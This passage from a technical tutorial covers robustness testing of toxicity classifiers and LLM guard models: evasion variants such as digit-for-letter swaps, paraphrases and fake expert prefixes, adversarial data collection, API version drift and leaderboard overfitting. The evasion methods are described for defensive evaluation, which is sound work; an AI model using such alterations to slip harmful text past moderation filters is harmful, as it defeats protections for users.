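The paper's abstract puts "up to" before these numbers, but its results section calls them averages. Averages fit the detailed results, where rates for single rules range from 0% to 100%. The paper didn't test all the products on the same languages and kinds of content, so the table is not a ranking. Some results also depend on few seed texts, such as the 33 spam seeds for Tencent.

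According to Wang and colleagues, most of these products seem to moderate audio by transcribing the speech and then moderating the transcript. If an echo garbles the transcription, the classifier may never receive the harmful words, in which case retraining it on more insults wouldn't help.

### When an alteration destroys the label

Metamorphic testing assumes that an alteration keeps the meaning, so it counts a changed decision as an error. MTTM's abbreviation rule, which produced the highest error rate for all three commercial text products, can break that assumption. The rule replaces English words with their first letters, which works for a phrase that people already abbreviate. But applying it to "idiot" in "You are an idiot" would seem to leave "You are an i", which a classifier should probably allow. Without a separate toxicity rating for the abbreviations, it is hard to know how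 many of those errors were real.

Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on a much larger scale in *TaeBench*. They ran 25 attack recipes on toxic comments and tweets. An attack recipe is a program that searches for changes to a text until a chosen classifier labels the result benign. Such a search is riskier than a fixed rule because it can succeed by making the text benign. One recipe turned a complaint about "incompetent idiots" running Seattle into one about "capable geeks". Most of the recipes required the altered text to stay similar to the original by some automatic measure, but this was evidently not enough to keep it toxic.

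The recipes produced 936,742 texts, which the team filtered in four steps. People then judged a random sample of 200 texts from each stage.

| Stage | Texts left | Share of all | Toxic, in people's judgment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before filtering | 936,742 | 100% | 88.5% |
| After removing exact duplicates | 475,248 | 50.7% | 88.8% |
| After removing poor grammar | 425,048 | 45.4% | 88.7% |
| After removing unnatural text | 401,782 | 42.9% | 88.0% |
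| After removing text judged non-toxic | 264,672 | 28.3% | 94.2% |

Only 28.3% of the texts were kept, partly because nearly half of all the texts were duplicates. The samples suggest that only about one raw text in nine was no longer toxic.

In the last step, Zhu and colleagues kept a text only if two models both judged it toxic: Mistral, a language model given five worked examples, and a RoBERTa classifier trained on 2,600 human labels. By a rough estimate from the sample percentages, this step removed about 33,000 non-toxic texts and left about 15,000, but it also removed about 104,000 texts that people would have called toxic.

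The models that check the labels are also toxicity classifiers, and the good variants they wrongly reject are ones they misclassified as harmless. The filter can therefore remove some of the most successful evasions and leave a suite that is easier than it should be. Developers can limit this problem by having people review samples of both the rejected texts and the ones they keep.

### Why harmless text needs the same alterations

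MTTM's variants can also serve as training data. Wang and colleagues retrained a BERT classifier with 300 variants that had fooled it, all labeled toxic. Before retraining, its error finding rates ranged from 12.0% to 81.4%, and afterwards none was above 5.9%. Accuracy on ordinary text fell only slightly, from 91.5% to 91.2%.

The tests would not reveal whether this seemingly easy repair had simply taught the classifier to flag odd spelling. The variants in the test were all harmful, and the ordinary test set consisted of unaltered tweets.

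Zhu and colleagues used the same recipes on harmless texts, this time searching for changes that made a classifier flag them. They then trained two classifiers, DistilBERT and Detoxify, with different additions to the usual training data.

| Classifier and added training data | Altered toxic texts missed | Altered harmless texts flagged | F1 on ordinary text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DistilBERT, nothing added | 75% | 56% | 81% |
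| DistilBERT, altered toxic texts | 15% | 75% | 80% |
| DistilBERT, both kinds in balance | 16% | 53% | 82% |
| Detoxify, nothing added | 54% | 2% | 84% |
| Detoxify, altered toxic texts | 23% | 23% | 83% |
| Detoxify, both kinds in balance | 23% | 4% | 82% |

Training on altered toxic texts alone made both classifiers much better at catching evasions but much worse on altered harmless text. The F1 score on ordinary text barely reflects either change. Adding an equal number of altered harmless texts kept nearly all of the improvement and removed most or all of the loss on harmless text. The Detoxify percentages seem to come from only 126 harmless texts, so the DistilBERT results are more reliable.

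Testing on harmless variants can also change which product looks best. On the variants made from Wikipedia comments, NeMo Guardrails missed 9% of the toxic texts, compared with 77% for Llama Guard. But NeMo flagged 60% of the altered harmless texts, while Llama Guard flagged 3%. These harmless texts are unusually hard because each had already fooled another classifier, so the rates don't estimate how often the products would flag harmless texts with ordinary typos.

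In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) built this symmetry into a dataset called DynEscape. They started with 20,000 toxic and 20,000 harmless comments and listed about 5,600 words that influence toxicity verdicts. Besides swear words, the list includes ordinary words that often appear in toxic comments, so harmless comments can contain them too. A program then altered both kinds of comment in the same nine ways, changing 20% of the words. Seven affect words or characters, for example by repeating or masking letters. The other two put distracting words or a made-up expert's introduction in front of the text. Because "id1ot" and an equally misspelled harmless word both appear in the data, a classifier cannot infer the label from the misspelling alone.

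Kang and colleagues kept only altered texts that got past detectors such as Llama 3, which left 4,308 for each type of alteration. Three students compared a sample of 450 with the originals and rated how well the meaning was preserved, giving an average score of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the finished dataset, Perspective averaged 64.7% accuracy and OpenAI's moderation service 62.5%, each about a quarter below its accuracy on the unaltered texts. Part of that drop comes from keeping only successful evasions. Such a suite is useful for finding where classifiers fail, but not for measuring how often an alteration succeeds.

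DynEscape also separates its nine types, so the team could train a classifier on one type and test it on the others. These classifiers did well on the type they were trained on, but often no better than chance on the rest. Training a classifier on repeated letters therefore may not prepare it for look-alike characters.

### Rewording a whole sentence

Restoring normal spelling does nothing against paraphrases, which have no odd spelling to fix. Studies of rewording also need a definition of "the same meaning".

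In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open guard models on reworded chatbot responses. One language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the responses, paraphrased them and judged which paraphrases kept the meaning. At least one paraphrase changed the guard's verdict for fewer than 1% of the responses it had confidently rated safe, but for between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe, depending on the guard.

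The second range is alarming because it suggests that rewording can often turn a confident "unsafe" into "safe", but there are reasons for caution. Rates as round as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that this group contained few responses. A response also counts as a failure if any of its paraphrases changes the verdict, which gives higher rates than counting each paraphrase separately. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, about 40% of responses would count as failures. The paraphrases were also rewordings of a chatbot's answers, and no one was trying to evade detection.

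One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to judge meaning. A guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe. Only the second sentence implies that the conversation is unsafe, but both are refusals, so a guard that rates the chatbot's answer should call both safe. A variant can therefore change the meaning slightly and still be a valid test, as long as its label under the policy stays the same.

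Pinneri and Louizos also found that training a guard to be more consistent can make it less accurate. They trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. When that score was the average for the set, verdicts changed less often, partly because the guards drifted towards rating everything safe, and accuracy on a separate set of human-labeled answers fell by about 1%. A target that leaned towards caution, unless the low scores were outliers, cut the average rate of changed verdicts by 45% to 81% and raised accuracy for five of the six guards. Developers who report consistency should therefore report recall and the false positive rate too.

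Achara and Chhabra tested four commercial services (OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective, Google Cloud Natural Language and Clarifai) with small, natural changes to the input. They found possible gaps in robustness, though such changes are not necessarily paraphrases.

### What to store with each variant

A variant without its history is hard to interpret when a classifier fails on it. TaeBench stores the recipe, the type of change, the constraints and the seed text with each example, along with the dataset and split that the seed came from. A suite that developers want to maintain also needs to show why they trust the label. For "You are an id1ot", the forum's record might look like this:

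| Field | Example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Case 17, "You are an idiot", test split | Comparing the two decisions and keeping variants of one seed together |
| Family | Digits for letters | Reporting each kind of alteration separately |
| Generator version | 2.1, one letter per listed word | Telling a weaker classifier from a more aggressive generator |
| Label check | Two of two reviewers say it is still an insult | Removing doubtful cases and measuring how often a rule destroys the label |
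| Policy version | Forum rules, version 4 | Finding the labels to review when the rules change |

The seed field also lets the data be split by seed, so that all variants of a seed go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, "You are an id1ot" could go into the training set while "You are an idi0t" stays in the test set, and the classifier would be tested on text nearly identical to what it trained on. Variants of one seed also tend to pass or fail together, like the cases from one HateCheck template.

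The generator entry should include any classifier that helped select the cases. MTTM drops seeds that the tested product fails to flag, while TaeBench and DynEscape keep variants that particular models misclassified. Someone who reuses the cases without knowing how they were selected could mistake a collection of known failures for a fair sample.

The policy version matters most for harmless variants. If the forum bans the word "idiot" outright, every variant of the comment about the keys needs a new label, and developers can see that the stored label is out of date only from the policy field.

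## DynaHate and Perspective API: versions of the corpus and of the classifier

As members of the forum invent new spellings, the developers will want to add them to the suite. Suppose version 4 of the classifier scored 92% on last year's suite and version 5 scores 89% on this year's. The classifier may have become worse, or the suite may have become harder. DynaHate, a hate speech corpus that grew in rounds, illustrates how additions can distort a comparison. Perspective API illustrates how a comparison can also be distorted when the texts stay the same but the classifier changes without notice.

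### Four rounds of writing against a model

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, built DynaHate between September 2020 and January 2021. They started with M1, a RoBERTa classifier they had trained on 468,928 texts from 11 public datasets. Annotators entered hateful and harmless texts, saw immediately how M1 classified them, and tried to make it misclassify them. The team then trained M2 on the old data plus the new texts, and the annotators tried to fool M2. The team produced M3 and M4 in the same way.

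The annotators' instructions changed from round to round. In round 1 they relied on their own ideas. In round 2 they received a list of known weaknesses to exploit, including swapped characters, stretched words and added spaces. In rounds 3 and 4 they took inspiration from real hateful posts, which they had to change substantially, and in round 4 each annotator focused on one target group.

From round 2 onwards, annotators created half of the texts by changing each text in the other half just enough to reverse its label, for example by replacing a protected group with "the local council". Many of these alterations work as contrast cases, but none are evasion variants, because an evasion variant keeps the seed's label.

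| Round | Texts | Share hateful | Model to fool | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | All errors |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 11,157 | 65% | M1 | 49.2% | 64.6% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 50% | M2 | 29.7% | 38.9% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 9,950 | 50% | M3 | 35.1% | 20.5% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 10,152 | 50% | M4 | 31.7% | 23.7% | 27.7% |

(The paper's prose swaps the two kinds of error, but only the order shown here fits the counts.)

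The falling error rate suggests that the models improved, but it doesn't measure by how much. According to Vidgen and colleagues, the annotators became more skilled, so later models were tested on harder texts and the improvement may be larger than it looks. But the later rounds also included alterations, which round 1 did not, and annotators wrote these without seeing the model's prediction. This alone could have lowered the error rate in those rounds.

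Annotators also agreed less on how to label the original texts in later rounds, with Krippendorff's alpha falling from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4. Some of the later "errors" may therefore be cases on which people disagree too.

It is fairer to compare the models on the same texts. The team set aside a tenth of each round as a test set and scored every model on all four sets. The table shows the macro F1 scores.

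| Model | Round 1 texts | Round 2 texts | Round 3 texts | Round 4 texts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| M1 | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| M2 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| M3 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| M4 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Trained on round 2 only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |
| Trained on round 3 only | 72.7 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 73.2 |
| Trained on round 4 only | 72.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 69.6 |

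M4 beats M1 on every test set, so the process produced a better model. But the gain from a single round may not extend to texts from other rounds. M2, trained with the round 1 texts added, scored 45 points higher than M1 on the round 1 test set but about 3 points lower on round 3. A developer who looked only at the round 1 test set would have greatly overestimated M2.

Scores on HateCheck also rose, from 60% for M1 to 95% for M4. HateCheck is not a fully independent test, though, because the weaknesses that annotators exploited in round 2 resemble its slices. The team also found 21 matches between DynaHate and HateCheck after removing capitals and punctuation.

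Annotators' personal style also inflated scores. In round 2, models scored well when the same people had written the training and test texts, and substantially worse when the team held out some annotators' work. About half of each test set therefore comes from annotators who contributed nothing to the training data. Such a split is possible only if the suite records who wrote each case.

### Why cases that fool one model are unfair to it

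M1's score of 44.8 on round 1 is no better than chance. The texts aren't that difficult in general, since the three models trained on a single later round score between 72 and 81 on them. Part of that lead comes from training on texts by the same team of annotators. But M1 also scores 16 to 21 points higher on rounds 3 and 4, when annotators were trying to fool its successors, than on round 1. Much of its poor result on round 1 seems to come from the way annotators chose the texts.

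This effect can be large. Suppose classifiers A and B each miss 10% of insults, independently of each other. The developers collect 100 insults that A missed and test both classifiers on them. A catches none and B catches about 90, although the two are equally good. In practice, classifiers miss some of the same insults. If B misses 40% of what A misses, it still catches 60, while A catches none.

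The same bias favors a new version over the old one. If the developers retrained A on the same data with a different random starting point, the new version would probably catch some of the 100 insults, and it couldn't do worse than A, which missed them all. Testing on old failures can therefore make a release look like progress when nothing has improved.

DynaHate has a milder form of the problem because it includes attempts that failed to fool the model as well as those that succeeded. Developers can reduce the bias further by comparing two versions of a classifier on cases collected before either existed. If they need newer cases, they can have annotators write equal numbers against each version.

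### Training on one variant family after another

A classifier retrained on each new evasion may also lose abilities it learned earlier. Kang and colleagues studied this with DynEscape, their collection of toxic and harmless comments altered in nine ways. They trained classifiers on one family of alterations at a time, in four orders, and compared them with classifiers trained on all the data together.

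| Training method | Accuracy after the first family | Average accuracy after the ninth |
|---|---:|---:|
| All the data together | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| One family at a time | 84.2% | 78.3% |
| ContiGuard | 87.2% | 86.5% |

Plain training on one family at a time ended 7.6 points below training on all families together. This gap is a better measure of forgetting than the fall from 84.2% to 78.3%, because the later figure covers more families, some of which may be harder. Final accuracy also varied from 74.1% to 80.5% depending on which families came first.

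Kang and colleagues propose ContiGuard, which tries to limit forgetting by mixing stored examples from earlier families into each new round of training and by training the new classifier to represent them much as the old one did. A language model also supplies each text's possible meaning and any clues that the text is toxic. The training strengthens features that help separate toxic from harmless text and suppresses those that don't.

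Final accuracy drops from 86.5% to 84.7% without the stored examples, and to 82.0% without the language model's notes. Much of ContiGuard's advantage therefore comes from having a language model interpret the altered text, which takes extra time and computing power for every comment.

The average also covers quite different results, from 80.6% on abbreviations to 92.2% on comments with a made-up expert's introduction. An average can stay steady even when the classifier starts missing some comments it used to catch. In one example, a version of ContiGuard without the language model caught a toxic comment containing look-alike characters, but missed it after training on inserted characters. A single comment is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why the forum should keep testing "id1ot" after teaching its classifier to recognise "i d i o t".

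### Perspective API's undated updates

The forum knows when it has retrained its own classifier, but users of Perspective API often don't know when the API's classifier has changed. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the service, announces some updates in an online group but has said it can't announce them all. Users also can't request an older version.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how Perspective's scores had changed on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. Researchers give these openings to a language model to see whether it continues them with toxic text. Perspective had scored the collection before September 2020, and the team used it to rescore the same texts in February 2023. The number of openings scoring above the 0.5 threshold for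 toxicity fell by 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676 (the paper gives 49%). About 10,000 openings were no longer classified as toxic, and 232 were newly classified as toxic.

Many of the new scores were clearly better. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for a question about developing an internet-connected product fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Jigsaw had good reason to release such improvements, but researchers caused problems by continuing to compare scores from before and after them.

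HELM, a public benchmark to which researchers keep adding language models, had this problem within about six months of its launch. One of its rankings orders models by the share of their continuations that Perspective classifies as toxic. HELM scored each model when it was added and kept the result. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored continuations of all 37 models. The toxic share changed for 13 models, and 24 changed rank.

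| Language model | Old toxic share | New toxic share | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| text-curie-001 | 10.7% | 9.0% | 35 | 23 |
| text-babbage-001 | 10.4% | 9.5% | 32 | 27 |
| text-davinci-002 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 31 | 34 |

The least toxic model has rank 1. Rescoring the same outputs moved text-curie-001 up twelve places, and text-davinci-002 dropped three although its own score stayed the same. These changes look larger as ranks than as percentages because many models had nearly equal scores. The models with the lowest toxicity barely moved, but someone choosing between two models in the middle of the table could have chosen differently after the rescoring.

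The updates also affected research on making language models less toxic. When the team rescored the output of UDDIA, then a new method for doing this, its result on one measure of worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The original comparison with competing methods took their results from an earlier paper, so it mixed scores from different dates.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores change, the maintainers should rescore all the earlier models too. For a suite of altered texts, the control set needs examples from every variant family, because an update that affects only misspelled words might leave the scores on plain insults unchanged.

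Perspective API will close at the end of 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company won't offer direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. After the closure, nobody will be able to check the scores in those papers by running the service again.

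To keep some comparisons possible, Hartmann and colleagues published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They released identifiers and scores without the texts, which remain available from the original datasets unless they have been removed. Developers can compare a future classifier with Perspective on those texts. But a spelling invented in 2027 will never have a Perspective score, and developers can't use the archive to recover scores from earlier versions of the service.

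Users of OpenAI's moderation service can reduce the same risk by requesting a dated snapshot of the model instead of "omni-moderation-latest" and recording its name. They still depend on OpenAI to keep the snapshot running.

### What changed when researchers reran HateBench

HateBench (Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests hate speech classifiers on text from language models. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* and found that several of its parts had changed or were missing.

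The original paper didn't state the classifiers' thresholds, so the team reconstructed them from the published files. OpenAI had deprecated the moderation model used in the original attack tests, so the new tests used a dated snapshot of its successor. The team couldn't tell whether Jigsaw had updated Perspective since the original tests.

On the original texts, most classifiers scored close to their published results. Perspective's F1 score was 0.819, compared with 0.821 in the original study, but the "unbiased" version of the Detoxify classifier rose from 0.730 to 0.811. Becker and colleagues attribute this to an updated model, but they also chose new thresholds to maximise F1, so it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

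The choice of threshold can affect results for one group much more than the overall results. In one analysis, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that praised gay people. The problem disappeared when the team went back to the original study's results, so they suspect their own thresholds caused it.

Generating the texts again produced a different dataset. Given the same kinds of prompts, GPT-3.5 wrote 455 hateful texts, down from 1,079 the first time. GPT-4 wrote none, down from 312, because its safeguards now blocked the prompts that had worked before. Test cases therefore need to be stored themselves, since keeping only the method for generating them does not ensure that they can be reproduced.

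The number of hateful texts from OPT, an open model, rose from 310 to 742 in the replication, even though the team used the same version of the model. People labeled the original texts, while the replication mostly used a language model. When tested on the original texts, that language model agreed with the human labels 86.4% of the time. Its agreement was lowest on texts from OPT, so some of the increase may come from the change in labeling.

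Reusing stored texts worked much better. The original study had published 120 hateful texts for testing whether altered versions could get past the classifiers. When Becker and colleagues repeated this test on Perspective and TweetHate, most success rates were within one percentage point of the published rates.

Because those 120 texts were still available, the replication could also detect a flaw in how they were selected. Every tested classifier was supposed to flag them before they were altered. For OpenAI's older model, however, the original study selected texts with a threshold of 0.055 but used 0.37 to decide whether an alteration had succeeded. Six texts scored below 0.37 from the start, so they counted as successful evasions before anyone had altered them. On a new sample with matching thresholds, success rates were 6.2 points lower on average, although chance differences between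 such small samples may explain part of the drop.

### When the rules change the right answer

Keeping the texts and the classifier fixed isn't enough to make results comparable if the policy changes. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which each of 2,000 texts has a separate label under each of four sets of rules. The rules cover comments on a news livestream, an esports chat, reviews on a shopping platform and discussions on a coding platform.

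Each set allows anything that it doesn't explicitly forbid. "You are an idiot" would be a violation only on the shopping platform, which forbids insults in general. The esports chat forbids insults based on gender, and the coding platform forbids insults about physical appearance. A classifier that always flags the sentence would be wrong in three of the four settings.

The texts also have labels that describe what they do and whom they target, such as "hate" and "nationality". Such labels help keep a test suite usable when the policy changes. If the forum stores "insult, no protected group" with each verdict, it can find every affected case when its rule on insults changes. But the labels have to be detailed enough for the new rule. If the forum banned the word "idiot", it would have to search the texts themselves again.

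Dong and colleagues found that the language models they tested often failed to adjust their verdicts when the rules changed. An outdated suite would hide this failure because it would still count the old verdicts as correct. The benchmark's labels deserve some caution, since three language models proposed them and people decided only when all three disagreed.

### A versioning scheme for the forum

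None of these projects provides a complete scheme for maintaining a suite, but the problems they encountered suggest what one should contain.

| Part | What the forum would keep | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen core | 1,000 texts that stay the same from release to release | Mistaking a harder suite for a worse classifier |
| Dated additions | New cases, with their date, source, writer and the classifier they were meant to fool | Unfair comparisons on one version's failures |
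| Sealed reserve | 500 texts that developers can't see | Score inflation through reuse |
| Relabeling log | Old and new labels, with the date, reason and policy version | Mistaking a rule change for a change in the classifier |
| Retirement rule | Conditions for removing a case, written in advance | Dropping cases because the classifier fails them |
| Run record | Classifier version, threshold, date and the score for every text | Results that nobody can interpret later |

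The frozen core is the part of the regression suite that allows comparisons over time. It should include harmful and harmless cases from every variant family that matters to the forum, so that a loss like the one in ContiGuard's example could show up. The forum should store a hash with the core, as *Alteron* does.

When the core eventually becomes outdated, the forum can run the same classifier on both the old and new cores before switching. If version 5 scores 94% on the old core and 88% on the new one, the six-point difference comes from the cases. Without this overlap, a chart of the forum's results would show a sudden drop that looked like a decline in the classifier.

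New cases go into the dated additions first. Suppose members start writing "id!ot" in March, and the developers collect 50 examples that version 4 misses. They can use some to train version 5 and the others to test whether the fix worked, with all variants of the same seed in the same group. None of the 50 should be used as evidence that version 5 is better overall, because the developers chose them because version 4 missed them.

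The forum needs the sealed reserve to support that broader claim. Someone outside the development team should choose its texts without seeing either version's classifications, and score it perhaps twice a year. If the developers start reading and fixing the failures, those cases should move to the ordinary suite, and new ones should replace them in the reserve.

The relabeling log covers mistakes as well as policy changes. After finishing their paper, Vidgen and colleagues found 18 alterations that hadn't reversed the label as intended. They kept these entries in the dataset and explained how to find them. This was better than silently correcting them, because later users would then have had a different test under the same name.

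Suppose the forum bans the word "idiot" outright, and 30 harmless cases in the core become violations. If version 4 had allowed all 30, its accuracy would drop by three points. The developers can use the stored decisions to recalculate every past version's result under the new labels without rerunning them. They should also keep the old results, which show how well each version followed the rules it was built for.

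The retirement rule might allow the removal of duplicates, texts that the forum can't legally keep, and cases whose correct label people can no longer agree on. An easy case should normally stay. If every recent version catches "You are an id1ot", the case doesn't help rank them, but it can still reveal that the next version has lost this ability. When the forum removes a case, it should recalculate earlier results without it.

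The run record should contain the raw scores as well as the decisions, so that developers can later work out what the classifier would have decided at a different threshold. For example, a comment that scored 0.62 would be allowed at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.6. For a hosted classifier with no version number, developers can record the date and rescore a control set regularly. They should also score new cases soon after collecting them, since the service may become unavailable.

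### Comparing two releases case by case

Suppose the forum runs versions 4 and 5 of its classifier on the 1,000 cases in its frozen core. Version 4 gets 880 right and version 5 gets 895. Because both versions classified the same texts, the developers can see which decisions changed.

| | Version 5 right | Version 5 wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Version 4 right | 855 | 25 | 880 |
| Version 4 wrong | 40 | 80 | 120 |
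| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

The new version fixes 40 cases and breaks 25, for a net gain of 1.5 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results of this kind, asks whether such a gain could easily be chance. It ignores the 935 cases on which the versions are both right or both wrong. If neither version were better, each of the other 65 would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like the result of a coin toss. With *b* fixes and *c* breaks, the test statistic is

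$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-25)^2}{40+25} \approx 3.46.$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.06, meaning that two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. An exact calculation with coin tosses gives about 0.08. The evidence leans towards version 5, but neither p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. A 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.1 to 3.1 points.

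Pairing the results makes the test more sensitive. If the developers knew only the two totals and treated them as results from separate sets of 1,000 texts, the p-value would be about 0.29. This is another reason to store the decision on every case.

The test assumes that the 65 changes are independent, which is doubtful for variants of the same seed. In the extreme case where the changes come in groups of five variants that always succeed or fail together, the developers would have only 8 independent fixes and 5 independent breaks, and the p-value would be about 0.58. They can avoid this problem by grouping the cases by seed before testing.

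They should also check how the fixed cases got into the core. If the team added 20 of the 40 because version 4 missed them, version 5 had a built-in advantage. Without those cases, there would be 20 fixes and 25 breaks, a small net loss instead of a gain. The team would have avoided this problem by freezing the core before building version 4.

Even a clear overall gain wouldn't settle whether to release version 5, because the 25 losses may have something in common. Suppose the changes fall into these slices:

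| Slice | Cases | Fixed | Broken | Net change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain insults | 400 | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| Insults with character swaps | 150 | 24 | 2 | +22 |
| Insults with added spaces | 100 | 1 | 16 | −15 |
| Harmless contrast cases | 350 | 7 | 4 | +3 |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 25 | +15 |

Recall on added spaces has fallen by 15 percentage points. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.0003, so chance is an unlikely explanation even after allowing for the four slices the developers looked at. The evidence is weaker if several of these cases share a seed, but the developers should still investigate the pattern.

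The developers should first read the 16 broken cases and check their labels. A higher threshold is an unlikely cause, because it would tend to lower recall on plain insults and character swaps too, and both improved. More likely, training on character swaps made the classifier worse at handling added spaces, or someone changed how the system splits text into words. If the developers can't fix the loss before release, they have to decide whether catching 22 more swapped spellings is worth missing 15 more spaced ones.

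## The Ladder leaderboard: what repeated scoring does to a fixed test set

After comparing versions 4 and 5 on the frozen core, the forum's developers will score version 6 on the same 1,000 texts, and then version 7. Each score influences what they try next. If they keep only the changes that raise the score, some will have helped just by chance on those particular texts. The resulting inflation of the score is called adaptive overfitting. Researchers have studied it mainly in competitions, where teams submit predictions for a test set with hidden labels and a public leaderboard ranks the teams by score.

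### A high score from coin tosses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a way to climb such a leaderboard without any skill at classification. Say the test set has 1,000 comments, each either harmful or harmless. A contestant who never reads them can do the following:

1. Make 100 lists of 1,000 labels by tossing a coin for every label, and submit each list to get its score.
2. Reverse all the labels in any list that scored below 50%, so that a list with 49% right becomes one with 51% right.
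3. For each comment, take the label that most of the 100 lists now give, and submit the result.

A coin-toss list typically scores about 1.3 points above or below 50%, so after step 2 the average list gets 51.3% right. The majority vote combines these small advantages. For any one comment, about 51.3 of the 100 votes are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so the final list scores about 60% on the test. On fresh comments it scores 50%, because every vote there is still a coin toss.

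Step 2 follows the code in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017). Blum and Hardt's version discards the lists that score below half, which would give about 57% here. A development team can do something similar without meaning to if it tries 100 small changes to a classifier and combines those that raised the score.

### How the error grows with the number of scorings

If developers choose *k* classifiers before seeing any scores, and the *n* test cases are a random sample of the text they care about, then

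$$\Pr(\text{any of the } k \text{ scores is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

The largest likely error therefore grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. This guarantee no longer holds once earlier scores influence later classifiers, because those classifiers then depend on the test cases. The coin-toss attack inflates the score roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, which grows much faster. For 1,000 test cases, the two formulas give:

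| Number of scorings | Largest error for choices fixed in advance (95% guarantee) | Average inflation from the coin-toss attack |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 5.9 points | 5 points |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 10 points |
| 400 | 7.0 points | 19 points |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 29 points |

Going from 25 to 1,000 scorings raises the guaranteed limit by about a quarter, but makes the attack almost six times as effective.

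### Publishing only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives contestants less information. The organizer chooses a margin *η*, such as one percentage point, and handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute its error rate on the hidden labels.
2. Compare this with the best error rate published so far.
3. If the new rate is lower by more than *η*, round it to the nearest multiple of *η*, publish it and treat it as the new best.
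4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

If the margin is one point and the best published accuracy is 88%, the Ladder reports 89% for a submission that gets 89.4% right, and 88% for one that gets 88.6% or even 60% right. The coin-toss attack soon stalls, because a random list reveals almost nothing unless it beats all the earlier ones, and that becomes less likely with every attempt.

The proof relies on counting. The published error rate can fall by *η* only about 1/*η* times, so there are relatively few possible histories of answers, and relatively few classifiers that those answers could lead a developer to submit. With a suitable margin, the gap between the published best score and the true one is at most of the order of

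$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, so a contestant gains little by submitting more. But the guarantee is weak for a small suite. For 1,000 cases and 100 submissions, Blum and Hardt's full formula gives an error bound of about 33 points, even with the best choice of margin. The forum would need roughly 280,000 cases to reduce the bound to 5 points.

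*The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions* simulates an attack on a leaderboard based on 4,000 random labels. The attack produced a strongly inflated result when the leaderboard published every score to five decimal places. With the Ladder, the result stayed within the range that chance would explain.

Blum and Hardt also propose a version that calculates the margin from how much two submissions' results differ from case to case. For the forum's versions 4 and 5, which disagreed on 65 of 1,000 cases, the margin would be about 0.8 points, so the Ladder would publish version 5's gain of 1.5 points. This is a lenient test, with a significance level of roughly 0.15, and they call it a heuristic.

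Applying this version to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition hardly changed the rankings. The competition had little overfitting to begin with, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard that is already reliable. It doesn't show that this competition needed the Ladder.

### Thresholdout and its budget

The Ladder tracks only the best result. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, an algorithm meant to let developers check any classifier. Developers can use the training data freely but can access the test data only through Thresholdout, which compares a classifier's accuracy on the two sets. If the two accuracies are close, it only confirms this; otherwise, it returns an estimate of the test accuracy with random noise added.

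If a classifier has 91% accuracy on the training data and 90% on the test data, Thresholdout might only confirm the training score, which reveals one bit of information. If the scores are 99% and 90%, it would return a noisy version of the test score, which reveals more and counts against a budget. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of test cases, as long as the number of times developers overfit grows no faster than the square of the number of test cases.

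The budget could run out quickly for a modern text classifier, even though it sounds almost unlimited. If the classifier has nearly memorized its training data, its training accuracy will be far above its test accuracy at every check, so each check will use up some of the budget. The general result also doesn't give the number of checks that a suite of 1,000 cases would allow.

### An attack on the Ladder, and a repair

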